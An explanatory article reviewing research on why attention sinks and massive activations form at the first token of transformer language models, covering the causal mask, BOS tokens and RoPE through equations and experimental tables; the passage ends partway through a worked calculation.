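# Why attention sinks and massive activations appear at the first token: self-concentration under causal masking and value non-mixing

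## What are attention sinks and massive activations, and what sets the first position apart?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In every layer, each token uses attention to take in a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. In many trained models, a large share of that weight goes to the first token of the sequence, whatever that token is. A token that draws attention this way is called an attention sink. The same token usually has a few numbers in its internal representation that are thousands of times larger than the typical entry. These are called massive activations.

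Attention sinks and massive activations both occur in many models. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies and found sinks in text models, image models and models that handle both. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call massive activations pervasive, but say that how a token develops them is still poorly understood.

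*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) traces attention sinks and massive activations in part to the first token having nothing before it. That token can attend only to itself, so attention returns its own value vector, while every later token gets a blend of several. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing what happens inside a layer and how researchers identify a sink.

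### Inside one decoder layer

The Llama models are a good example because later open models such as Qwen and Mistral borrowed much of their design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the full equations.

Each token starts as a vector of *d* numbers, looked up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of two blocks: an attention block, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads a rescaled copy of it and adds its output to the original:

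$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state. Because blocks only add to the stream, a large number written by one block stays there until a later block writes its negative. Before a block reads a hidden state, RMSNorm (shown here without its learned scale factors) rescales it to a fixed length, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its original length. One very large entry therefore shrinks the others. For example, RMSNorm turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02).

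An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the normalised hidden state at position $i$. Each head multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q R_i^{\top}, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K R_i^{\top}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

Queries and keys serve only to set the weights. Values are the content that moves. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

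$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i k_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i k_m^{\top}/\sqrt{d'})}$$

where $d'$ is the width of the head. This is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each query sum to one, so a head has no way of attending to nothing. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. (In practice the program adds minus infinity to the scores of later positions, whose exponentials are then zero.) The mask is there because training asks for a prediction at every position at once, and a token with access to later positions could simply copy the answer.

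The head then averages the values and sends the result through an output projection $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j W_O$$

The outputs of all the heads add up to the output of the block.

The matrices $R_i$ come from rotary position embedding (RoPE), the most common way to encode token positions. RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key, but not in the values, by angles proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the two rotations partly cancel, leaving a rotation that depends only on the distance between the positions.

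The feed-forward block of a Llama model is gated. It projects its input in two different ways, passes one result through a smooth switch called SiLU, multiplies the two entry by entry, and projects back down:

$$F(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\big)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into about zero. In the positive case, the block multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of that input.

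### How a sliding cache exposed the sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to make models generate text without end. A model that generates token by token stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent entries, say the last 1,024.

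A plain sliding cache, which keeps only the latest tokens, fails badly as soon as the first tokens leave it. With this kind of cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity dropped to 5.40. The content of those four tokens probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the opening of a book can hardly contain much information about text tens of thousands of tokens later.

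They repeated the comparison on other models with different numbers of first tokens kept, holding the total size of the cache fixed for each model:

| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
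| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Nearly all of the recovery comes with the very first token. Only Llama-2-7B gains noticeably from the next three.

The softmax formula accounts for the collapse. If the first token holds 80% of a head's weight and is removed from the denominator, the remaining weights must again sum to one, so each becomes five times as large. The head then produces an output unlike any that the later layers received in training. Xiao and colleagues averaged attention maps from Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences, and the results suggest that the model has such heads. Attention stays mostly local in layers 0 and 1, and goes heavily to the first token from layer 2 onwards.

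To test whether the first tokens matter for their meaning or their position, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, and they took this as evidence that position matters. Line breaks are not a perfectly neutral replacement, because in some models they attract attention themselves, but Llama-2-13B, the model in this test, does not seem to be one of them.

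### Massive activations

The evidence on line breaks comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which was the first paper to describe massive activations as a phenomenon in their own right. (A different Sun is first author of the paper with the Llama equations.) Others had seen parts of the phenomenon before. Timkey and van Schijndel reported values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2 in 2021, and Heimersheim and Turner noticed in 2023 that the first token's hidden state in GPT-2 grows much faster than other tokens' hidden states.

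An activation here is one entry in one token's hidden state. Sun and colleagues count it as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the whole hidden state. They call this definition loose. These are the five largest magnitudes they found at a given depth in three models:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
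| Llama-2-7B | 2622.0 | 1547.0 | 802.0 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1264.0 | 781.0 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7100.0 | 5296.0 | 1014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 0.3 |

The largest entry in Llama-2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. The fifth largest exceeds 100 but is only about 785 times the median. Sun and colleagues count four massive activations in this model, out of roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence. In Llama-2-13B, the values drop so steeply after the second that no reasonable threshold would change the count.

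The locations are as regular as the sizes are odd. In Llama-2-7B the massive activations sit in entries 1415 and 2533 of the hidden state, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B they sit in entries 2100 and 4743 and on the first token only, whatever it is. Mixtral adds punctuation and some light words such as "and" and "of". The first token is on the list in every language model that Sun and colleagues describe. The values also barely move from text to text: over 100 sequences the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. (Massive activations are distinct from the "outlier features" of the compression literature, which are large at most tokens.)

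Massive activations also appear suddenly: in Llama-2-7B they are absent after layer 0 and fully present after layer 1. (Sun and colleagues count layers from one and so write "layer 2".) In 2026, Sun and colleagues traced the change to the feed-forward block of layer 1. In the attention maps of Xiao and colleagues, attention shifts towards the first token in the next layer. This order suggests that the activation helps cause the sink, though timing alone cannot establish that.

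### A score for sinks

A model such as Llama-2-7B has more than a thousand heads, too many to judge by looking at attention maps. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed a score that most of the later experiments use. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, take one head $h$ in one layer $l$, and average the attention that position $k$ receives from every position able to see it:

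$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{i,k}^{\,l,h}$$

Then count the share of all $L \times H$ heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{L \cdot H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big(\bar{\alpha}_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\big)$$

The usual threshold is 0.3. Here is the calculation for an invented model with one layer and three heads, given four tokens as input. Each entry is one position's attention weight on position 1.

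| Attention to position 1 | Sink-like head | Local head | Indifferent head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| from position 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| from position 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| from position 3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| from position 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.275 | 0.52 |

Two of the three averages exceed 0.3, so the sink score of position 1 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

On natural text, Gu and colleagues found scores for the first position of 0.99 in Llama-3-8B, 0.97 in Mistral-7B, 0.92 in Llama-2-7B and 0.77 in GPT2-XL. When they fed the models tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the scores fell to 0.91, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.70 respectively. This is better evidence than the line-break test that the sink does not depend on meaning, since random sequences have essentially none. The drops also show that content has some influence, most of all in Mistral-7B. Sinks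 appear even in models as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters.

The score doesn't distinguish a head that gives the first token 31% of its attention from one that gives it 95%. A change in the score can therefore mean that a few heads changed a lot or that many heads barely crossed the threshold. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis.

### Why short sequences look like sinks

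The third head in the invented example should not have counted. It spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, which is the opposite of a sink, and it passed because the sequence was short.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Under even attention, position $i$ gives each of the $i$ tokens it can see a weight of $1/i$. The average attention to position 1 is then

$$\bar{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right) = \frac{H(T)}{T}$$

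where $H(T)$ is the harmonic sum. For 16 tokens $H(T)$ is about 3.38 and the average is 0.21. For 64 tokens $H(T)$ has risen only to 4.74, and the average has fallen to 0.07. A head with no preference at all passes the threshold of 0.3 in any sequence of up to 9 tokens, and a threshold of 0.2 in any sequence of up to 17.

Experiments by Kiya and colleagues support this. They ran five models on sequences of a single repeated token. Gu and colleagues had proved that a model without positional encodings spreads its attention exactly evenly over such a sequence. With RoPE, the weights still vary with distance, so those in individual heads fall above and below the even value. The table compares the predicted average with the range of first-position scores across the five models.

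| Length | Predicted average | Score at threshold 0.2 | Score at threshold 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.000 to 0.007 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.000 to 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

At length 16 and threshold 0.2, these sequences appear to have a sink as strong as that of natural text. Kiya and colleagues attribute this to ordinary fluctuations around a higher baseline. The baseline given by the harmonic sum is already above the threshold, so no fluctuation is needed to explain the result.

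Gu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 and a fixed sequence length of 64 because they had found that the score tends to fall as sequences get longer, and to fall faster under stricter thresholds. So scores from different lengths are not comparable, and a score from a very short sequence may be meaningless.

Other definitions have a version of the same problem. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some multiple of the average total, for instance 1,000 times. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total received is always 1. With a multiple of 1,000, no token can qualify in a sequence of 1,000 tokens or fewer, however uneven the attention is.

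### Three peculiarities of position one

Kiya and colleagues identify three features of the first position that could explain why it is special. These features normally occur together, at least in models with a special opening token, so we cannot separate their effects just by observing a model in ordinary use.

One difference is the token that usually occupies the first position. The tokenizers of Llama and Mistral models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every input, while those of Qwen2 and Pythia do not. A model could learn to treat this token as a sink. But the BOS token starts the input less consistently in training than in use. Developers commonly join training documents into one long string and cut it into equal chunks, which can begin anywhere in the text. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-2's BOS token was added before the cutting, so the first token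 of each chunk was mostly random.

The positional code also sets the first position apart. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector, and one of these vectors is used only at position 1. RoPE marks the first position less directly. It gives the first key its own rotation, but position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so the first token stands out by always being the farthest away.

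Finally, the causal mask affects position 1 in two ways. Every later token can attend to it, and it can attend only to itself. Xiao and colleagues argue that a token visible to all the others is easier to train into a sink. But visibility decreases only gradually with position. In a sequence of 64 tokens, position 2 is visible to 63, which makes it almost as good a candidate as position 1. By contrast, the number of tokens a position can attend to changes abruptly, from one at position 1 to two at position 2.

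Kiya and colleagues build on that second effect, which they call self-concentration. Set $i = 1$ in the softmax formula and the numerator and the denominator are the same number, so $\alpha_{1,1} = 1$ in every head of every layer, whatever the query and the key. The attention output reduces to

$$y_1 = v_1 W_O$$

As Gu and colleagues point out, the first token's hidden state involves no attention in the proper sense. It depends only on the token's own starting vector, and later tokens can't change it. Two texts that open with the same token therefore have identical hidden states at position 1 in every layer.

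RoPE also drops out of this equation, because it acts only on queries and keys, and the first token's attention weight on itself is 1 regardless. In a RoPE model, the positional code therefore cannot cause the first token's unusual hidden state, including its massive activations. It could still contribute to the sink by affecting how well later tokens' queries match the first token's key.

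## Does the BOS token or the positional encoding cause the sink?

In Llama and Mistral models, the BOS token is normally in the first position, so either the token or the position could cause a sink there. Kiya and colleagues separated the two explanations by swapping the BOS token with the token at position 16. The sink should move to position 16 if the BOS token causes it, and stay at position 1 if the position does.

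They ran the test on 100 sequences of 64 tokens from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, using the three of their five models whose tokenizers add a BOS token. These are the sink scores at the usual threshold of 0.3:

| Model | Position 1, BOS first | Position 1, BOS moved | Position 16, BOS first | Position 16, BOS moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
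| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

After the swap, position 16 became a sink in all three models, and position 1 remained one, though a weak one in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B the two positions' scores add up to 1.68, so on average both must be sinks in at least two-thirds of the heads. Both can pass the threshold in the same head, for example when each receives 40% of the head's attention.

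Massive activations behaved similarly. In a shorter example from Llama-3.2-3B, with the BOS token at position 12 of 16, both the BOS token and the first token had massive activations in a middle layer. The moved BOS token develops massive activations before it becomes a sink in Llama-2-7B, but after it becomes one in Mistral-7B.

Kiya and colleagues conclude that the BOS token and the first position both contribute to the sink. The BOS token's contribution cannot come from self-concentration, because when the token is at position 16, it can attend to fifteen earlier tokens. Presumably its starting vector alone is enough to cause the sink.

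### Mistral without its BOS token

Kiya and colleagues also measured the models with no BOS token anywhere in the input. The first position still scored 0.93 in Llama-2-7B and 0.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Mistral-7B it scored 0.03, slightly less than position 16 in the same texts. By the usual measure, Mistral-7B therefore has no first-position sink without a BOS token.

The threshold hides some of the attention Mistral still gives the first position. At 0.2 that position scores 0.23, so more than a fifth of the heads give it well above the 0.07 that even attention would produce. The score at position 16 hardly depends on the threshold, falling only from 0.039 at 0.2 to 0.029 at 0.5. That would fit a few sequences in which nearly every head has a strong sink at position 16, perhaps because a full stop or another token that attracts attention happened to fall there. Mistral may therefore still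 have a sink in these texts, but at a different position each time. This is a guess, because Kiya and colleagues give scores for only six of the 64 positions (position 8 scored 0.07 and position 32 scored zero).

Another result makes Mistral's behavior harder to interpret. In Gu and colleagues' random-token experiment, an earlier version of Mistral-7B scored 0.75 at the first position, apparently without a BOS token. (The same model scored 0.00 on sequences of one repeated token, which would be strange if they had started with a BOS token.) So at least one version of Mistral can turn an ordinary first token into a sink. The difference from the other Mistral result could be due to the model version or the texts.

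### What the first token was during training

Training may explain Mistral's dependence on BOS. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained Llama-style models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each. In one setup they cut the training text into chunks in the usual way, so any token could come first, and in another they put a BOS token at the start of every chunk. They measured the sink on 100 new texts, with and without a BOS token in front.

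| Training | Test input | Sink score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any token first | BOS, then text | 0.65 | 2.69 |
| Any token first | Text only | 0.65 | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS, then text | 0.91 | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Text only | 0.0005 | 7.56 |

Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. Converted to perplexity, it rises from about 15 to about 1,900 in the last row. The model that always had a BOS token in training loses both its sink and most of its ability to predict text when the token goes missing. The model that had all sorts of first tokens makes a sink of any of them. (Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit over-mixing, the gradual blending of token representations.)

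They also trained models in which tokens could attend only within their own document. Fixing the BOS token in first place had the same effect in these models. Without the token, the score dropped from 0.91 to zero and the loss rose to 7.78. The sink depended less on the BOS token when training put one before each document but didn't fix one at the start of each chunk. That model scored 0.83 with a BOS token and 0.50 without, and its loss barely changed.

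These runs also show that self-concentration is not sufficient for a sink, at least in a model trained without ordinary tokens in the first position. In the models that lost their sink, the causal mask still forced the first token to attend only to itself.

Gu and colleagues trained small models with one particular token always at position 2, or always at position 3. The sink formed at that token, with scores of 0.69 and 0.70, and the first position scored zero. A constant token can evidently carry the sink even where the mask lets it attend to its predecessors. But a constant token isn't necessary, because when they replaced the first token of each training chunk with a random one, the sink stayed at position 1 and its score rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

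One of their variations fits neither explanation. When the first two tokens were random in training, the sink moved to position 2, which scored 0.14 compared with 0.02 for position 1. Position 2 had no constant token, and only position 1 had nothing before it.

Mistral-7B's training data may have had a BOS token at the start of most sequences. Llama-2's training chunks may have mostly begun with arbitrary tokens, which would explain why its first-position sink hardly needs BOS. Both explanations are inferences from Barbero's runs. Neither Barbero and colleagues nor Kiya and colleagues examined how the developers of these models prepared their data, and Kiya and colleagues suspect a difference in architecture. Mistral also doesn't fully match the small models in Barbero's runs, because its first position still scored 0.17 with an ordinary token in the swap test, whereas the small models lost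 their sinks entirely.

### Giving the first key another rotation

In the other models, something about the first position produces a sink without any BOS token. RoPE could contribute by helping later tokens' queries match the first token's key. To test this, Kiya and colleagues removed the BOS token and gave the first key the rotation of another position *r*, drawn at random from 2 to the end of the sequence:

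$$k_1 = x_1 W_K R_r^{\top}$$

All other rotations stayed the same. If later tokens attended to the first token mainly because of its rotation, its sink score should have dropped sharply.

| Model | Original, threshold 0.3 | New rotation, threshold 0.3 | Original, threshold 0.5 | New rotation, threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
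| Qwen2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The first four models keep nearly all of their sinks at the usual threshold. Qwen2-7B shows a modest loss at the stricter one, so the rotation seems to matter a little there.

Attention scores depend on the difference between the query's and key's rotations, so for any query before position *r*, the first key is now rotated as if it came later in the text. The sink persists even though the causal mask rules out this arrangement in training. The test is less severe for Pythia-1B, which applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's coordinates.

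Mistral-7B should not count as a fifth success. It had almost no sink to lose, and why its score rose is unclear.

The main limitation is that Kiya and colleagues changed only the first token's key. This alters that key's relation to every later query, but the queries keep their usual relations to all the other keys, which compete with the first one for attention. RoPE could still contribute through that competition. Kiya and colleagues say they have not ruled out every contribution from RoPE and leave tests of the query side to future work.

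### Training with other positional schemes, or none

Changing a trained model shows what it relies on, but not whether training without RoPE would have produced a sink. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, on 5 billion tokens, changing only the positional encoding. They measured the sink without a BOS token.

| Scheme | How it marks position | Sink score | Loss |
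| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Leaves order to the causal mask | 0.20 | 3.81 |
| Fixed vectors | Adds sine and cosine values to each starting vector | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| Learned vectors | Adds a learned vector for each position | 0.33 | 3.79 |
| Relative bias | Adds a number to each attention score according to distance | 0.36 | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | Lowers each attention score in proportion to distance | 0.21 | 3.71 |
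| RoPE | Rotates queries and keys | 0.18 | 3.73 |

Every model formed a sink, including the one without positional encoding. In that model, only the causal mask distinguishes one position from another, so the mask must be enough to give the first token its special role. The ALiBi model formed a sink even though ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens and the first token is always the most distant.

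Gu and colleagues conclude that positional encoding does not affect whether sinks emerge. It may well affect how strong they are. Both schemes that add a position vector to the token's starting vector had sink scores nearly twice RoPE's. The relative-bias model had the highest score, but it trained so poorly that the number is hard to interpret. In GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, the sink depends heavily on one of them.

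### GPT-2's first position vector

When a sequence repeats a single token, models with RoPE give every position the same hidden state. Gu and colleagues found no first-position sink in Llama and Mistral models on such sequences. GPT2-XL, which adds a different position vector to each token, still had a first-position sink score of 0.62.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position vector with the fifth, the score fell to 0.002. When they swapped the two vectors, position 5 scored 0.58 and position 1 only 0.01. The sink moved with the vector to position 5, where the token can attend to four earlier tokens. So in GPT2-XL, a token can become a sink without self-concentration.

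Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how this happens in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned constant, called a bias, to every query and key:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$$

Multiplying a query by a key therefore gives four terms:

$$q_i k_j^{\top} = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_Q b_K^{\top} + b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + b_Q b_K^{\top}$$

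The terms with $b_K$ are the same for every token that position $i$ can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term is the ordinary match between two tokens. The one that matters for the sink is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

This query-bias term depends on the token receiving attention, not the token giving it. If $\Delta_1$ is large, position 1 gets a higher score from every later token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that $\Delta_1$ is much larger than the same term at other positions across most heads in the deeper layers.

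The reason begins with the first position vector, $p_1$. GPT-2 adds it to the first token's starting vector, and the feed-forward block of layer 0 transforms it. Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate the result by running each position vector through that block on its own and adding back the original:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + F_0(p_i)$$

The massive activations at position 1 are entries 138, 378 and 447 of the effective positional encoding, each with a value more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

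The approximation leaves out a good deal, but at position 1 its direction almost perfectly matches the actual change that the position vector makes to the feed-forward result, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The match is rougher when the layer's attention and normalisation are included, with a median similarity of 0.76.

The key projection, $W_K$, is the last part of the circuit. The product $b_Q W_K^{\top}$ contains one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and the weights tend to be largest at the same three entries where the first token has its massive activations, which makes $\Delta_1$ large. This means the key computed from the first position's effective encoding points in roughly the same direction as the query bias, while keys from the other positions tend to point away from it.

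To test this circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 300 inputs of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematical problems and computer code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each input gave to position 1, across all heads in layers 3 to 10. Perfectly even attention would give about 0.034. The unchanged model and nine interventions gave these results:

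| Intervention | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors after the layer-0 feed-forward block | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the BOS token's starting vector to zero before adding position | 0.561 | 99.7% |
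| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Replacing one position vector is enough to remove the sink. Position 1 then gets only half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, although the mask still forces it to attend only to itself. Which token is there makes almost no difference.

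The raw-vector swap is consistent with the GPT2-XL experiment, where swapping position vectors moved the sink, because the two experiments intervened at different points. Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors at the input, before the feed-forward block could transform them. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the output of that block, exchanging only the part that points along the original position vectors. Their result means that later layers depend on the transformed signal, which the block produces from the original vector.

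Other rows show that the circuit doesn't fully explain the sink. Without query biases, attention to position 1 is still more than seven times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. Zeroing the key weights for the massive entries leaves about two-thirds of the baseline attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute. They also skipped every feed-forward block, because later blocks process the position signal in a similar but weaker way, so that test doesn't isolate the first block's effect.

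### Which models the finding covers

GPT-2's sink depends on its position vectors, but models trained without such vectors can form sinks by other means. Removing the vectors from GPT-2 disrupts weights that were trained with them. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that the other parts of the circuit they found in GPT-2 are not necessary for sinks in general either, since many models without query biases have strong sinks, as do some without feed-forward blocks. They conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits, though they studied only GPT-2 and did not identify the alternatives.

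The deciding factor seems to be where the positional code enters the model. GPT-2 adds it to the residual stream, so it can directly give the first token an unusual hidden state. RoPE, ALiBi and relative biases act only on attention scores, which have no effect on the first token's hidden state. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B have query biases, and a term like $\Delta_1$ could help create their sinks, but the massive activations that term depends on would have to come from something other than a position vector.

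The claim that positional encoding does not cause the sink therefore applies to RoPE models, with direct evidence from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B. Even for these models, Kiya and colleagues have shown only that the first key's own rotation matters little. The claim is false for GPT-2, and it can't really be tested on Mistral-7B without a BOS token.

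## Does forcing a token to attend only to itself make it a sink?

If the first key's rotation matters little, self-concentration is the remaining candidate. To test it, Kiya and colleagues gave a token in the middle of a text the same peculiarity. They removed the BOS token and overwrote the attention weights of the token at position 16, in every head of every layer:

$$\alpha_{16,16} = 1, \qquad \alpha_{16,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j < 16$$

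The token at position 16 kept its own starting vector and rotation. All other tokens computed their attention as usual, so they could attend to it or ignore it. The sink score includes the token's weight on itself, which the intervention sets to 1, but in a sequence of 64 tokens that is one of 49 weights in the average and adds at most 0.02.

### What follows from the equations alone

In a RoPE model, part of the outcome is predictable. When a token attends only to itself, as the first token does, its attention output doesn't depend on its position or on any other token. The token at position 16 therefore has the same hidden state after every layer as it would at position 1. If it would develop massive activations as the first token, it must also develop them at position 16.

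Nearly any token would become a sink if it were forced to attend only to itself. In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, where a token can attend only to itself. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, including 31,887 of the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B, but they rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values.

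Kiya and colleagues measured the length of the hidden state at position 16 at each layer and found signs of massive activations in all five models, though they were weaker in Mistral-7B. This result is expected from the equations, so it mainly confirms that the intervention worked. The equations don't determine whether later tokens will attend to the token at position 16 when the text already has a sink at position 1.

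### The result at position 16

They do, in four of the five models. These are the sink scores at threshold 0.3, again averaged over 100 WikiText sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Position 16, untouched | Position 16, self-concentrated | Position 1, untouched | Position 1, after the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.007 | 0.840 | 0.931 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.922 | 0.879 |
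| Qwen2-7B | 0.000 | 0.509 | 0.817 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.734 | 0.670 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.037 | 0.151 | 0.034 | 0.020 |

The neighbours at positions 15 and 17 stayed below 0.02 in every model, so the sink forms at the altered token rather than around it. The token's position hardly matters. When Kiya and colleagues repeated the test elsewhere, the four responsive models scored between 0.49 and 0.85 at position 8 and between 0.47 and 0.82 at position 32.

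Mistral-7B reached only 0.13 and 0.09 at those positions. This weak response is less surprising given that, without a BOS token, Mistral's first token is also self-concentrated and scores only 0.03. An intervention that reproduces the first token's hidden state cannot be expected to create a strong sink in a model where the first token itself isn't one. It is unclear why position 16 scores somewhat higher than position 1, though the kinds of tokens that open WikiText passages may contribute.

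The type of text makes a bigger difference than the position, at least in Llama-2-7B. Its score at position 16 was 0.84 on WikiText, 0.64 on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, and 0.56 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.2, the three scores were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.89. The new sink is therefore present in almost as many heads on SlimPajama and GSM8K as on WikiText, but it receives less attention in each. This is probably because Llama-2-7B also turns the first full stop or line break into a sink, which would take some of the attention when the text contains one. Qwen2-7B scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on all three sets.

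Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently obtained the same result in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They changed the mask so that the token at position 11 could not attend to earlier tokens, left the mask unchanged for later tokens, and plotted the average attention each token received. In Llama-2-7B, position 11 became a new sink. A middle token in Llama-3-8B also became a sink in the same test. Blocking earlier tokens is equivalent to overwriting the weights, but the replication is still useful because it adds a model that Kiya's group did not test and does not depend on a threshold.

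### Why the new sink vanishes at a stricter threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, the effect seems to disappear. The first token's own score also drops sharply:

| Model | Position 16 after, threshold 0.4 | Position 16 after, threshold 0.5 | Position 1 before, threshold 0.5 | Position 1 after, threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
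| Qwen2-7B | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explanation is that two sinks now have to share what one used to receive. Take a head that gives 90% of its attention to sinks, and suppose that every token after position 16 splits this equally between positions 1 and 16. Each sink then gets 45% from each of those 48 tokens. The average for position 16 is

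$$\bar{\alpha}_{16} = \frac{1 + 48 \times 0.45}{49} \approx 0.46$$

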